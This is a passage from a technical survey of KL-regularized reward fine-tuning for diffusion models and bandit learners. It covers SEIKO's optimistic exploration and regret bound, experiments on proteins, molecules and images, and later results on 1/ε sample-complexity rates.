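Suppose 90% of the reference model's molecules belong to family A and 10% to family B, with β = 0.25 and C = λ = 1. The first 24 queries all returned family A, which now has an estimated reward of 0.4 and a bonus of 1/√25 = 0.2. Family B has an estimate of 0 and a bonus of 1, so the optimistic rewards are 0.6 for A and 1 for B. A model trained on these rewards, with the usual penalty for leaving p₀, produces B about 35% of the time. Without the bonuses, it would produce B about 2% of the time, and the learner would need about 46 queries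 on average to see one.

Uehara and colleagues offer two versions for neural networks. The UCB version applies the formula above to the features in the network's last layer. The bootstrap version resamples the data as BRAID does, but uses the highest prediction from its three or four networks as the optimistic reward.

### Two KL penalties

The training objective in round i is

(average of uᵢ under p) − β · KL(p‖p₀) − β(i−1) · KL(p‖pᵢ₋₁).

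The first penalty is the usual one for moving away from the reference model. The second, the step penalty, limits how far the model moves in one round, and its weight grows over the rounds.

The paper is inconsistent about this weight. Its algorithm gives round i the weight βᵢ₋₁, but its regret theorem sets βᵢ = α(i−1), where α is the β used here. Together, these would give the first round a step penalty of −β, which cancels the penalty for leaving the reference model and makes the update formula divide by zero. The weight shown above follows the appendix proof, which uses βᵢ₋₁ = (i−1)α.

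The two penalties in round i have a total weight of βi. The derivation of p* from the regularized value works here too, and gives

pᵢ(y) ∝ pᵢ₋₁(y)^((i−1)/i) · p₀(y)^(1/i) · exp(uᵢ(y)/(βi)).

Each model depends on the one before, but the dependence unrolls. Round 1 gives p₁ ∝ p₀ · exp(u₁/β). Round 2 takes the square root of this, multiplies it by the square root of p₀ and by exp(u₂/(2β)), and arrives at p₀ · exp((u₁ + u₂)/(2β)). Continuing in the same way,

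pᵢ(y) = p₀(y) · exp( [u₁(y) + … + uᵢ(y)] / (βi) ) / Zᵢ.

So pᵢ is the best model for the average of all the optimistic rewards so far, not for the latest one. This makes the model steadier but slower to respond to changes in the rewards. If an output had an optimistic reward of 1 for the first 100 rounds and 0 for the next 100, the reward used in training would still be ½.

The unrolled formula also explains how SEIKO avoids invalid outputs. In the theory, an output is valid if the reference model can produce it, and all other outputs have reward 0. Since pᵢ is p₀ multiplied by a positive factor, it is zero wherever p₀ is zero, however large the bonus. The learner therefore never queries outputs that the reference model can't produce, so it can't discover any good ones among them.

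In practice the boundary is less sharp, because a diffusion model adds Gaussian noise as it generates, which gives almost any output some tiny probability density. Suppose the reference model produces outputs from a nonsense region with probability 10⁻³⁰, and the optimistic reward is mistakenly 1 higher there than everywhere else. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the region's relative weight by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and its probability remains negligible. At β = 0.01, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, about 3 × 10⁴³, and the region gets nearly all the probability. Uehara and colleagues typically assume a very small β, so the fitted reward also has to be sensible for outputs that the reference model almost never produces.

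### Why training replaces direct sampling

The formula for pᵢ gives relative probabilities but no practical way to draw samples. A diffusion model produces outputs without computing their probabilities p₀(y). Rejection sampling works without p₀(y) by generating outputs from the reference model and keeping each with a probability that depends on its average optimistic reward. But at β = 0.01, an output whose reward is 0.2 below the maximum is kept with probability e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million.

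SEIKO changes the generation process instead. Over a short time h, a diffusion model moves the current sample x by h · b(x) and adds Gaussian noise of variance σ²h to each coordinate. The neural network determines the drift b, which also varies with time. Fine-tuning replaces the reference drift b₀ with a new one. For a single step, the two models then have Gaussian distributions with the same variance and with means h‖b − b₀‖ apart. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is

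h · ‖b − b₀‖² / (2σ²).

Adding this up over all the steps gives the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete paths from noise to output. *Scalable Diffusion SBI for Compositional Inference under Simulator Misspecification* (2026) describes fine-tuning in the same terms and notes that the two models must have the same noise level and the same distribution of starting points. If the starting distributions differ, the KL divergence between them adds to the total.

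The update is now a control problem. The program searches for the drift that maximizes the optimistic reward at the end of the path minus the penalties for steering along the way. It simulates a batch of paths, adds up both penalties, and follows the gradient to adjust the network's weights. The gradient comes from the fitted reward, so the true reward can be a laboratory measurement with no gradient.

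This objective penalizes changes to paths, while the formula for pᵢ came from penalizing changes to outputs. The paper's first theorem shows that the two have the same optimum. The KL divergence between two path distributions splits into two parts:

KL(paths) = KL(outputs) + average KL(paths that lead to the same output).

Reward depends only on the output, so changing how the model reaches a given output adds a penalty without increasing the reward. The best drift therefore keeps those paths as they were in the reference model, which makes the second part zero. For the step penalty, the previous model must also have this property, which Uehara and colleagues prove by induction over the rounds.

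The theorem also allows training to change the distribution of starting points, but the paper's implementation keeps it fixed for simplicity, which can prevent the model from reaching the optimum. Suppose half of the starting points always lead to a dull output with reward 0 and the other half to a good output with reward 1. At β = 0.25, the optimum produces the good output 98% of the time by drawing starting points from the second half more often. With a fixed starting distribution the share stays at 50%, because changing where the first half leads would incur an infinite penalty. The gap is probably much smaller in a real diffusion model, where noise added along the way weakens the influence of the starting point.

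### The guarantee and its proof

Let q be any model to compare with. If the uncertainty estimates are valid in every round, the second theorem guarantees

J(q) − [J(p₁) + … + J(p_T)]/T ≤ (2/T) · [sum over i of the average of ĝᵢ under pᵢ].

The left side is the average regret against q. For linear rewards, the right side is of order d/√T up to logarithms, which gives the familiar d²/ε² queries for an average regret of ε.

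The proof starts by replacing the true reward with the optimistic one. Write Uᵢ for the regularized value computed with uᵢ. Because uᵢ is never below the true reward, J(q) is at most Uᵢ(q). Because uᵢ exceeds the true reward by at most 2ĝᵢ, J(pᵢ) is at least Uᵢ(pᵢ) minus twice the average of ĝᵢ under pᵢ. Therefore

J(q) − J(pᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(q) − Uᵢ(pᵢ) + 2 · (average of ĝᵢ under pᵢ).

The difference between the two Uᵢ terms can be positive in a single round, because pᵢ maximises an objective that also contains the step penalty. But it cannot be positive in total. Under a KL-penalized objective, the shortfall of any model equals the penalty weight times its KL divergence from the optimum. Applying this identity to round i gives

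Uᵢ(q) − Uᵢ(pᵢ) ≤ β(i−1) · KL(q‖pᵢ₋₁) − βi · KL(q‖pᵢ).

When we sum over all rounds, the second term of each round cancels the first term of the next, leaving −βT · KL(q‖p_T), which is never positive.

The remaining term, the average of ĝᵢ under pᵢ, is the expected bonus at the next query, because that query is drawn from pᵢ. A query with a large bonus is informative and lowers the bonus of every output with similar features. With a single family of outputs and C = λ = 1, the squared bonuses are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows like log T. With d features, the sum of the squared bonuses is of order C² · d · log T, so the average bonus is of order C · √(d/T), ignoring logarithms. Since the regression has to be accurate for d unknown weights at once, C grows like √d, and the average bonus is of order d/√T.

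The proof also works without the step penalty. If each round maximised only Uᵢ, then Uᵢ(pᵢ) would be at least Uᵢ(q) by definition, and there would be nothing to cancel. The penalty's benefit must therefore come from training in practice, where small changes to a neural network are often more reliable than large ones.

### Comparison with the linear bandit

SEIKO's rate is the standard one for linear bandits. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2008), in *Linearly Parameterized Bandits*, proved that when the arms form a unit sphere in d dimensions, the best possible regret over T rounds is of order d√T. For noise of variance 1 and at least d² rounds, their lower bound is 0.006 · d√T. For any other closed and bounded set of arms, their upper bound is larger by a factor of log^(3/2) T, regardless of the number of arms.

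When the reward is linear, a huge output space therefore requires more computation but not more queries. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, point out that even when the arms form a ball, nobody knows how to run the standard optimistic algorithms in polynomial time, because they have to search over arms and plausible weights together. SEIKO uses gradient training for a similar search over outputs, and the theorem assumes that the training succeeds.

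The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues also reaches this rate, without using optimism. It first estimates the length of the unknown weight vector, then explores every direction, and finally commits to the arm that looks best. Exploring and then committing gave regret of order T^(2/3) for K unrelated arms, but it achieves d√T when the arms form an ellipsoid, because a small error in direction reduces the reward by only about the square of that error. The outputs of a diffusion model may not form such a smooth shape in feature space, so this argument does not directly apply to them.

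Zhang and colleagues' lower and upper bounds both have a leading term proportional to σd√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a score. The number of queries for a given average regret is then proportional to σ²d², so an instrument with half the noise needs a quarter as many queries.

The other differences concern the competitor. In a linear bandit, regret compares the learner with the single best arm. SEIKO's theorem compares it with a model q, after subtracting a penalty of β · KL(q‖p₀) from q's reward. For a model that always produces the same protein y, the divergence is log(1/p₀(y)), which is about 230 if p₀(y) is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The penalty is then about 0.002 at β = 10⁻⁵, which is trivial, and 23 at β = 0.1, which rules the model out as a serious competitor. For continuous outputs such as images, a model that always produces the same output has infinite divergence, so any useful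 competitor has to spread its probability over a range of outputs.

Rare outputs are much less of a problem here than with fixed data. Suppose good outputs make up one millionth of the reference model's samples. If the scored data came from that model, BRAID's simpler bound would contain a coverage coefficient of a million, and the required number of scores would grow in proportion. In SEIKO's bound, a competitor that produces only good outputs loses about β · log(1,000,000) ≈ 14β in value, and the number of queries does not change. SEIKO avoids the extra queries because its model moves towards the good outputs as it learns. SEIKO also relies on the linear assumption, which makes the early scores informative about rare outputs even though they all come from common ones.

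SEIKO's analysis uses the KL penalty to define the value and to keep outputs valid. It does not use the penalty to reduce the number of queries, though later work shows that the penalty can lead to faster rates.

### The bound at real budgets

Suppose the reward is linear in 64 features and takes values between 0 and 1. With the 2,000-query budget of SEIKO's protein experiment, d/√T is 64/44.7, or about 1.4. That bound is uninformative because the untrained reference model has a shortfall of at most 1 without any queries. Its reward is at least 0 and it has no KL penalty, while no competitor has a value above 1. Reducing d/√T to 0.1 takes about 410,000 queries.

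These figures leave out the constants and logarithms. With unit-length features and weights, λ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, the paper's full expression gives about 2.4 after 2,000 queries and falls to 0.1 only after about nine million. For larger query budgets, the simple formula 64/√T gives somewhat lower values, 0.64 for the 10,000 queries of the molecule experiment and 0.52 for the 15,360 of the image experiment. But 64 features is a modest assumption, since the network used as the true reward in the protein experiment has 200 units in its last hidden layer, and d = 200 would give 4.5 after 2,000 queries.

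These numbers are not predictions, for two reasons. First, an effective dimension can replace d. If most features hardly vary among the outputs, or vary together, the learner has fewer directions to explore. With an effective dimension of 10, the simple formula gives 0.22 after 2,000 queries and reaches 0.1 after 10,000. Second, the bound covers the worst case. For an ordinary linear bandit of about this size with noise of standard deviation 1, the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues is σd/(16√T), or 0.09 after 2,000 rounds. These results alone therefore don't determine whether the average regret at that budget would be closer to 0.1 or to 1.

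### What the experiments found

Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on three tasks. In the protein task, the model generates variants of green fluorescent protein and the reward is brightness. In the molecule task, the reward is a score for how closely a molecule resembles known drugs. In the image task, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 to produce pictures with high aesthetic scores. The prompts were animal names, and they tested the model on six animals that were not in the training prompts.

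They compared two versions of SEIKO with four other methods, all with the same query budget:

- **Non-adaptive** spends every query on samples from the reference model, fits a reward once, and fine-tunes the diffusion model on it.
- **Guidance** also scores samples from the reference model, but leaves that model unchanged and uses a fitted reward to steer each sample during generation.
- **Online PPO** is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from the true scores, without fitting a reward model.
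- **Greedy** runs SEIKO's loop without the bonus and without the step penalty.

The numbers below are regularized values with β = 10⁻⁵, which makes the penalty almost irrelevant, so they are close to average rewards.

| Method | Proteins (2,000 queries) | Molecules (10,000 queries) | Images (15,360 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | 3.66 | 0.82 | 7.22 |
| Guidance | 3.62 | 0.73 | 5.78 |
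| Online PPO | 3.63 | 0.76 | 6.13 |
| Greedy | 3.62 | 0.72 | 6.24 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 3.84 | 0.86 | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 3.87 | 0.88 | 7.77 |

SEIKO did best on all three tasks, with leads well beyond the reported variation between runs. On the image task, it scored 8.17 ± 0.33, and the next best score was 7.22 ± 0.18. Collecting new data did not help on its own. Online PPO and the greedy method both collect new data from their own improved models, but they scored below the non-adaptive method on every task.

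The comparison doesn't show which part of SEIKO produced the improvement, because the greedy method lacks both the bonus and the step penalty. The settings suggest that the penalty mattered more, at least for UCB. The paper lists C = 0.002 for proteins and molecules and C = 0.01 for images, and its formula caps the bonus at C. The UCB version beat the greedy one by 0.22 on proteins and 1.93 on images. If the code applies the same cap, a bonus of at most 0.01 is unlikely to explain much of the 1.93 gain on images.

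The protein task was also narrower than the number of possible sequences suggests. Two proteins from the same fine-tuned model differed on average by two to three edits out of 237 positions. There are about 15 billion ways to make three substitutions in a protein of that length, far fewer than the 10³⁰⁸ possible sequences. The bootstrap version had the highest value and the least variety, with an average difference of 2.2 edits, compared with 2.5 for the non-adaptive method.

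These experiments involved no laboratory or human rater, whereas *HERO*, by Hiranaka and colleagues, collects feedback from people during training. The "true" reward was always a trained network. For proteins, the team trained it on the same 33,637 measured sequences as the diffusion model, so its scores for new sequences are extrapolations. For images, it was a public predictor trained on more than 400,000 aesthetic ratings. That predictor is a small network on top of CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of features. If the learner also builds its reward model on CLIP, as in the later rerun of this task, it starts with the features that determine the true reward. Realizability then holds almost by design, which is unlikely with real brightness measurements. The public code, *SEIKO* on GitHub, covers only the image task.

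The experiments also depart from the theorem's setting, which assumes an update after every query. The protein experiment used four batches of 500, and the image experiment used batches of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. Uehara and colleagues expect the guarantee to carry over to batches with minor adjustments. But the bonus cannot change within a batch, so the learner may query the same unfamiliar region hundreds of times before it refits the reward. Each task also had one fixed budget, so the results do not test whether the shortfall shrinks like 1/√T.

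### The image task with a different update

Kang, Lee and colleagues reran the image task with the same batches and the same 15,360 queries in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (December 2025). Their method, SQDF, keeps SEIKO's loop and two kinds of bonus but changes how the diffusion model learns from the fitted reward.

SEIKO's gradient passes back through many noise-removal steps, which takes a lot of memory and can be unstable. SQDF adjusts one step at a time. It removes a little noise from a partly noisy image, then predicts the final image with a consistency model, a network that turns a noisy image into a clean one in a single jump. The fitted reward scores that prediction, and the gradient passes back through only one noise-removal step. Early steps have little influence on the final image and their predictions are poor, so SQDF gives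 them less weight. It also reuses earlier samples to preserve variety.

| Method | Aesthetic score | Match to prompt (ImageReward) | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with KL penalty | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, UCB | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.32 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.24 |
| SQDF, UCB | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| SQDF, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.53 |

On the aesthetic score alone, SQDF and the bootstrap version of SEIKO score nearly the same. SEIKO's UCB version scored 7.49, well below the 8.17 in the original paper, and the ranking of the two SEIKO versions reversed. Such differences are not surprising with three runs per method, but they make the exact size of SEIKO's original lead unreliable.

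The methods differed more in qualities the aesthetic score doesn't measure. SEIKO's pictures no longer matched their prompts well and looked much more alike. In another of the paper's experiments, on a related set of animal prompts, unmodified Stable Diffusion has a prompt-match score of 0.93 and a diversity of 0.75. The aesthetic predictor doesn't take the prompt into account, and the KL penalty was the only protection against this drift. Kang and colleagues set the penalty's weight to 0.01 for SEIKO, following the public code, and to 1 for SQDF. The original SEIKO paper lists 1 for its image task. The weights may not be directly comparable, because the methods compute the penalty differently, but some of SEIKO's drift may come from a weak penalty rather than from its update.

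SQDF produced better pictures without extra queries, but its 80 training updates took about 490 seconds each, or about eleven hours in total on two graphics processors.

### When the update or the uncertainty estimate is wrong

In SEIKO's theorem, every update finds the exact optimum, so two methods with the same queries and the same bonus would produce the same model. The rerun shows that this is far from true in practice. The original image experiments trained only a small set of added weights, for five passes per round, and sent the gradient back through a random number of the 50 noise-removal steps.

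Without the step penalty, the proof still works when updates are inexact, but the bound is weaker. If training in each round ends 0.05 below the best achievable Uᵢ, the bound on average regret increases by 0.05, and no number of queries will remove this addition. With the step penalty, the proof is more fragile because terms from consecutive rounds cancel only if pᵢ is both the exact optimum of one round and the starting point of the next. If training produces a different model, the terms no longer match, and their difference is multiplied by βi, which grows from round to round.

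The uncertainty estimate has to hold for all valid outputs in all rounds at once, and neither practical version guarantees this. In the UCB version, the theory requires C to be at least √λ times the bound on the length of the weight vector, plus a term for noise. For images the paper lists λ = 0.001, so if the weights have length up to 1, the first term alone is about 0.03, three times the C used in the experiment. In the bootstrap version, if each network is equally likely to predict too high or too low on a given output, independently of the others, the highest of three predictions is at least the true reward 88% of the time, and the highest of four 94% of the time. Networks trained on overlapping data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figures are probably lower.

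New scores soon correct an optimistic reward that is too high. But if the optimistic reward of an excellent output is too low, the model may never produce that output, and the error can persist through every round. The theory therefore requires a large enough bonus.

After the last query, no new score can reveal an overestimated reward, but SEIKO still trains its final model on the optimistic reward, as in every other round. A developer who intends to use that model would have good reason to subtract the uncertainty from the estimated reward in the last update, as BRAID does.

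## When the KL penalty lowers the number of queries

SEIKO's guarantee requires about d²/ε² queries for a linear reward, the same as a bandit algorithm with no KL penalty. But when the target ε is smaller than the penalty weight β, the penalty can reduce the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/(βε). With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, this factor falls from a million to ten thousand, before multiplying by the factors that depend on the size of the problem.

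Zhao and colleagues proved this rate in 2024 for models that produce one output per prompt. Earlier analyses of the same objective used the standard bandit argument and so got 1/ε². Ji and colleagues credit Tiapkin and colleagues with the first 1/ε rate, found in 2023 for a learner that explores a multi-step environment.

### Why small errors cost so little

Two outputs, A and B, are enough to explain the gain. Let Δ be the true difference r(A) − r(B), and suppose the learner estimates it as Δ + δ. Without a penalty, the learner always produces the output with the higher estimated reward. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the learner loses |Δ| in reward each time. This can happen whenever |Δ| is smaller than |δ|, so an estimation error of δ can reduce the reward by about |δ|.

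With the penalty, the odds of A against B under the optimum p* are the reference odds times exp(Δ/β). The learner's model has exp((Δ + δ)/β) in the same place, so its log-odds are off by δ/β. Write q for the probability of A under p*. For small δ, the loss follows in three steps:

1. A shift of δ/β in the log-odds changes the probability of A by about q(1 − q) · δ/β.
2. The KL divergence between two distributions this close is about the squared change divided by 2q(1 − q), which is q(1 − q) · δ²/(2β²).
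3. The shortfall is β times the divergence, or q(1 − q) · δ²/(2β).

Since q(1 − q) is at most 1/4, the shortfall is at most δ²/(8β). This bound holds for every δ, not only small ones.

Suppose the learner makes T queries, half on each output, and each score has noise of standard deviation s. Each output's average score has variance 2s²/T, so δ² is 4s²/T on average, and the expected shortfall is at most s²/(2βT). Therefore, s²/(2βε) queries are enough to reduce the expected shortfall to ε. Halving ε doubles this number instead of quadrupling it.

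For example, suppose A and B have rewards 0.52 and 0.48, and the learner's estimates are reversed. Without a penalty, the learner always produces B and loses 0.04. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces both equally often, the optimum produces A about 60% of the time and the learner about 40%, so the learner loses 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008. If the rewards differed by a tenth as much and the learner still had them reversed, the loss would be ten times smaller without the penalty (0.004) and a hundred times smaller with it (0.00008), because the learner would produce fewer excess B's and each would lose less reward.

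The bound δ²/(8β) is too pessimistic when the error is much larger than β. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, uses a formula that covers both cases. Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, one of them is better by Δ, and the learner cannot tell which. Whatever probabilities it chooses, its loss averaged over the two possibilities is at least

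β · log cosh(Δ/(2β)), where cosh x = (exp(x) + exp(−x))/2.

This is close to Δ²/(8β) when Δ is much smaller than β, and close to Δ/2 when Δ is much larger. Telling the two outputs apart takes about 1/Δ² queries, so the formula also shows how fast the loss can fall:

| Gap Δ | Queries to detect it | Loss before then, no penalty | Loss before then, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
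| 0.1 | about 100 | 0.05 | 0.012 |
| 0.01 | about 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.000125 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 queries reduces the loss tenfold without a penalty and about a hundredfold with one.

Zhao and colleagues show that, for any number of outputs, the shortfall is at most 1/β times the variance of the reward error across outputs. The bound uses the variance because an error that is the same for every output does not add to the shortfall. This variance is taken under the optimal model for a reward partway between the true one and the estimated one. The learner never samples from that model, so a proof of the fast rate has to show that the estimate is also accurate on its outputs.

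### A lower bound and a two-stage method

The 2024 paper proves that the penalty cannot help much more than this. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm faces some problem on which it needs at least on the order of

min( log N/(βε), log N/ε² )

queries, where N is the covering number of the reward class at scale ε. The term with β is the smaller one exactly when ε is less than β. The same lower bound holds for scores and for comparisons. Ji and colleagues explain where log N comes from. The hard problem has only two outputs per prompt but many prompts, each with its own unknown reward difference. Each extra prompt multiplies the number of candidate reward functions, so log N is proportional to the number of prompts, and the learner has to learn about each one separately.

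To reach this rate, Zhao and colleagues use a method with only two rounds of labelling and no exploration bonus:

1. Sample m outputs from the reference model, query their scores, fit a reward function by least squares, and train an intermediate model on it with the usual penalty.
2. Sample n outputs from the intermediate model, query their scores, refit the reward function to all m + n scores, and train the final model.

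The first stage has to make the reward error smaller than β on every output. After m scores, the average squared error on the reference model's samples is about (log N)/m. The squared error on the worst output can be D² times as large, where D² is the reference model's coverage coefficient. The first stage therefore needs about D² · (log N)/β² scores.

That level of accuracy matters because the reward enters the model through exp(r/β). If the reward errors are at most β, the probabilities that the intermediate model and the model in the variance bound give to any output differ by at most a factor of exp(4), about 55. Scores from the second stage therefore measure the error on the outputs that matter for the bound. The average squared error there is about log N/n, so the shortfall is about log N/(βn), and getting it down to ε takes n of about log N/(βε).

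Coverage therefore adds to the count instead of multiplying it. The total is about

log N · ( D²/β² + 1/(βε) ),

while the older analysis needs about C²/ε² queries, with C the largest ratio between the probabilities that any model and the reference model give an output. Take the earlier example of a reference model that produces molecule family A 99% of the time and family B 1% of the time, where D² and C are both 100. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is 10,000 + 10,000, while C²/ε² is ten billion. At ε = 0.01, however, the bracket only falls to 11,000, because the first stage does not depend on ε. By then 1/ε² is itself only 10,000. The method gets the full benefit of the fast rate only when ε is below β/D², which is 0.001 here.

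With comparisons, both stages need exp(B) times as many queries, where B is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 2.7 for rewards up to 1 and 148 for rewards up to 5. The method suits human labelling because the model changes only once, between the two batches. Zhao and colleagues also analyse a weaker condition, which limits the probability ratio only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The number of queries then becomes C/(βε), where C is the largest ratio among those models. Coverage again multiplies the count, and they leave open whether it has to.

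### Logarithmic regret without a coverage assumption

A developer may not know how well the reference model covers the good outputs. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, removed the coverage condition by bringing back optimism. Their algorithm, KL-UCB, is SEIKO's loop without the step penalty and with exact training. Its regret is at most of order

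(1/β) · (eluder dimension) · log(NT),

with N now the size of the reward class. Apart from logarithms of T and 1/ε, this gives (eluder dimension) · log N/(βε) queries, or d²/(βε) for a linear reward with d features.

The proof has to deal with the same unsampled in-between model, and optimism makes this easy. Let u be the optimistic reward, which is never below the true reward r. As the reward moves gradually from r to u, the outputs with the largest excess u − r gain probability, so the average squared excess never decreases. It is largest under the final model, from which the learner draws its next query. The shortfall in that round is therefore at most 1/β times the average of (u − r)² under that model, which is at most 4/β times the average squared bonus.

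Earlier proofs, including SEIKO's, add up the bonuses themselves. They use the fact that the trained model is at least as good as any other under the optimistic reward, but they ignore by how much. In the earlier case of a single family of outputs, the bonuses add up to about 2√T, but their squares only to about log T. Including the constants in the two proofs, with β = 0.1, the bounds on regret are:

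| Queries | Bound from the sum of bonuses | Bound from the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 397 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,997 | 576 |

At this β, the new argument starts to give a better bound than the old one after about 10,000 queries. With β = 0.01, its bound would be ten times larger and still worse than the old one at a million queries. Wang and colleagues prove that when the penalty is strong, a learner can also reach polylogarithmic regret without any bonus.

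### Two regimes for K arms

For K separate arms, Ji and colleagues came close to a complete answer in March 2026. They analysed a version of KL-UCB in which the bonus of an arm with n queries is proportional to 1/√n, and proved lower bounds that nearly match. Leaving out constants and logarithms of K, the regret is:

| Penalty weight | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| β at least √(K/T) | (K/β) · log² T | (K/β) · log(β²T/K) |
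| β below √(K/T) | √(KT log T) | √(KT) |

With K = 100 arms, T = 1,000,000 queries and β = 0.1, β exceeds the threshold √(K/T) = 0.01, so the upper row applies. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the penalty reduces the regret from √(KT) = 10,000 to K/β = 1,000, and the average shortfall from 0.01 to 0.001.

The threshold can also be written as T = K/β², which is 10,000 queries here, or 100 per arm. With that many queries, the learner can estimate each arm's reward to within about β = 0.1. Before that point, the reward errors are larger than β and the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem. Afterwards, the loss in round t falls like K/(βt) instead of √(K/t).

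The logarithms make a large difference at this scale. With all constants set to 1, the factor log² T ≈ 191 raises the fast upper bound to 191,000. The ordinary optimistic proof, which works for any β, gives √(KT log T), or about 37,000. By these formulas, the fast bound becomes smaller only after about 57 million queries. One of its two factors of log T comes from the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and the lower bound shows that some such factor is necessary. The other comes from making the bonuses large enough to be valid in all T rounds at once. Ji and colleagues suspect that this second factor arises because their guarantee holds with high probability, and that a bound on expected regret could avoid it. The lower bound has a factor of only log 100 ≈ 4.6, which gives 4,600. The real advantage at a million queries is therefore probably less than tenfold.

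A simulation in the same paper supports the existence of two regimes. It used four arms with rewards Δ, 2Δ, 0 and 0, ran for a million rounds, and recorded the worst regret over many values of Δ. Without a penalty, this regret grew like √T after the first 100 rounds. With a penalty, its growth slowed over time, and slowed more for larger β. In theory, the regime changes at K/β² rounds, which is 100 for the largest penalty weight tested, β = 0.2, and a million for the smallest, β = 0.002.

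Ji and colleagues prove the lower bound for strong penalties with a new kind of hard problem, which raises or lowers the reward of half of the K arms by about √(K/t), too little to detect with t queries. The learner misjudges a constant fraction of these arms, and the small losses add up to about K/(βt) in round t. The usual hard problem, which hides a single slightly better arm among K, proves a regret of only 1/β, without the factor K. This is because a strong penalty keeps the best model spread over all the arms, so a mistake about one arm affects only about 1/K of the outputs.

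The same proof shows that even a learner judged only on its final model needs about K/(βε) queries. In the example with 100 arms and β = 0.1, this is about a million queries for ε = 0.001, compared with 100 million for K/ε².

### Fixed data

The penalty also helps in the *offline* setting, where the learner cannot choose its queries. Work in this setting uses pessimism, as BRAID does. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) combines pessimism with the penalty's curvature. Its coverage measure C* is the largest ratio of an output's probability under the best model p* to its probability under the reference model, which was also used to collect the data.

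In May 2026, *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* settled the case of separate arms up to logarithms. For S prompts with A arms each, the smallest achievable shortfall from n scores is about

- S·A·C*/(βn) when β is at least √(S·A·C*/n), and
- √(S·A·C*/n) when β is smaller.

The number of scores is then about S·A·C*/(βε) for ε below β, and S·A·C*/ε² otherwise. With one prompt, 100 arms, C* = 10, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first formula gives one million scores, compared with ten million from the second. Coverage multiplies the number of scores here, rather than adding to it as in the two-stage method, because a learner with fixed data cannot collect a second batch from a better model.

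The penalty itself limits how bad coverage can be. With rewards between 0 and 1, p* can raise the probability of an output by at most a factor of exp(1/β). So C* is at most 55 for β = 0.25 but can reach 22,000 for β = 0.1.

The factor A is surprising, because with no penalty the corresponding rate is √(C*/n) regardless of the number of arms. The difference comes from problems with several equally good arms. Suppose 33 of 99 arms are equally good and the reference model picks all 99 equally often. Without a penalty, a best model may always pick one good arm, which gives a ratio of 99. With even a tiny penalty, the best model spreads evenly over all 33, and the ratio is only 3. This small ratio makes the data look informative, but each arm still gets only one in 99 scores, and the extra factor A corrects for this.

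These results use KL(p‖p₀), which penalizes the trained model for producing outputs that are unlikely under the reference. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead uses KL(p₀‖p), which penalizes the model for dropping outputs that the reference produces. The paper proves a 1/ε rate for this penalty too, and shows that the rate returns to 1/ε² when the penalty is weak.

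### Several decisions in a row

In a game or a robot task, a learner makes a sequence of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues extends logarithmic regret to this setting, with an additional factor of H² for sequences of H steps. In November 2026 Liu found the exact dependence on sequence length, up to logarithms, for a learner with a simulator.

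Liu considers K combinations of a state (a situation) and an action. Rewards further in the future count for less, and the effective horizon H is roughly the number of steps that still matter. The learner needs about

KH³ / (ε · max(ε, β))

samples, plus KH samples to get started. For ε below β this is KH³/(βε), and for larger ε it is KH³/ε². No algorithm can do better when ε is below roughly the smaller of H and H²/β. The best earlier bound was the smaller of KH³/ε² and KH⁵/(βε). With K = 1,000, H = 10, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the count falls from 100 million to 10 million.

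In this branch of the literature, the paper's phrase "generative model" means a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner names, not a program that generates images or text. The samples in Liu's count tell the learner about these transitions, since it already knows the rewards. When a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the next state is known because it is the text so far plus the new token, but someone has to score the finished answer. The formula therefore doesn't count labels. It is relevant here because the two regimes still appear in long sequences, and the fast one has no worse dependence on H than the slow one.

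Liu also tested the regimes in a small simulated environment with H = 40. The worst shortfall fell like 1/√N until N, the number of samples per state-action pair, reached about H³/β², and like 1/N after that. In a separate test, Liu traced the factor H³ to repeated visits. If a path returns to the same state about H times, an error about that state counts every time. When Liu replaced the loops with chains of distinct states, the shortfall grew only about as fast as H². On randomly generated problems, the shortfall was several orders of magnitude smaller than H³/β suggests, so the worst-case count can far exceed what an ordinary problem needs.

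### Rewards outside the learner's class

All the results so far on fitted reward functions assume realizability. In June 2026, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, worked out what happens to KL-UCB when the true reward is not in the learner's class. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and outputs, of the function in the class that fits the true reward best. Their bound on regret is of order

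(1/β) · [ (eluder dimension) · log(NT) + T·ζ² ].

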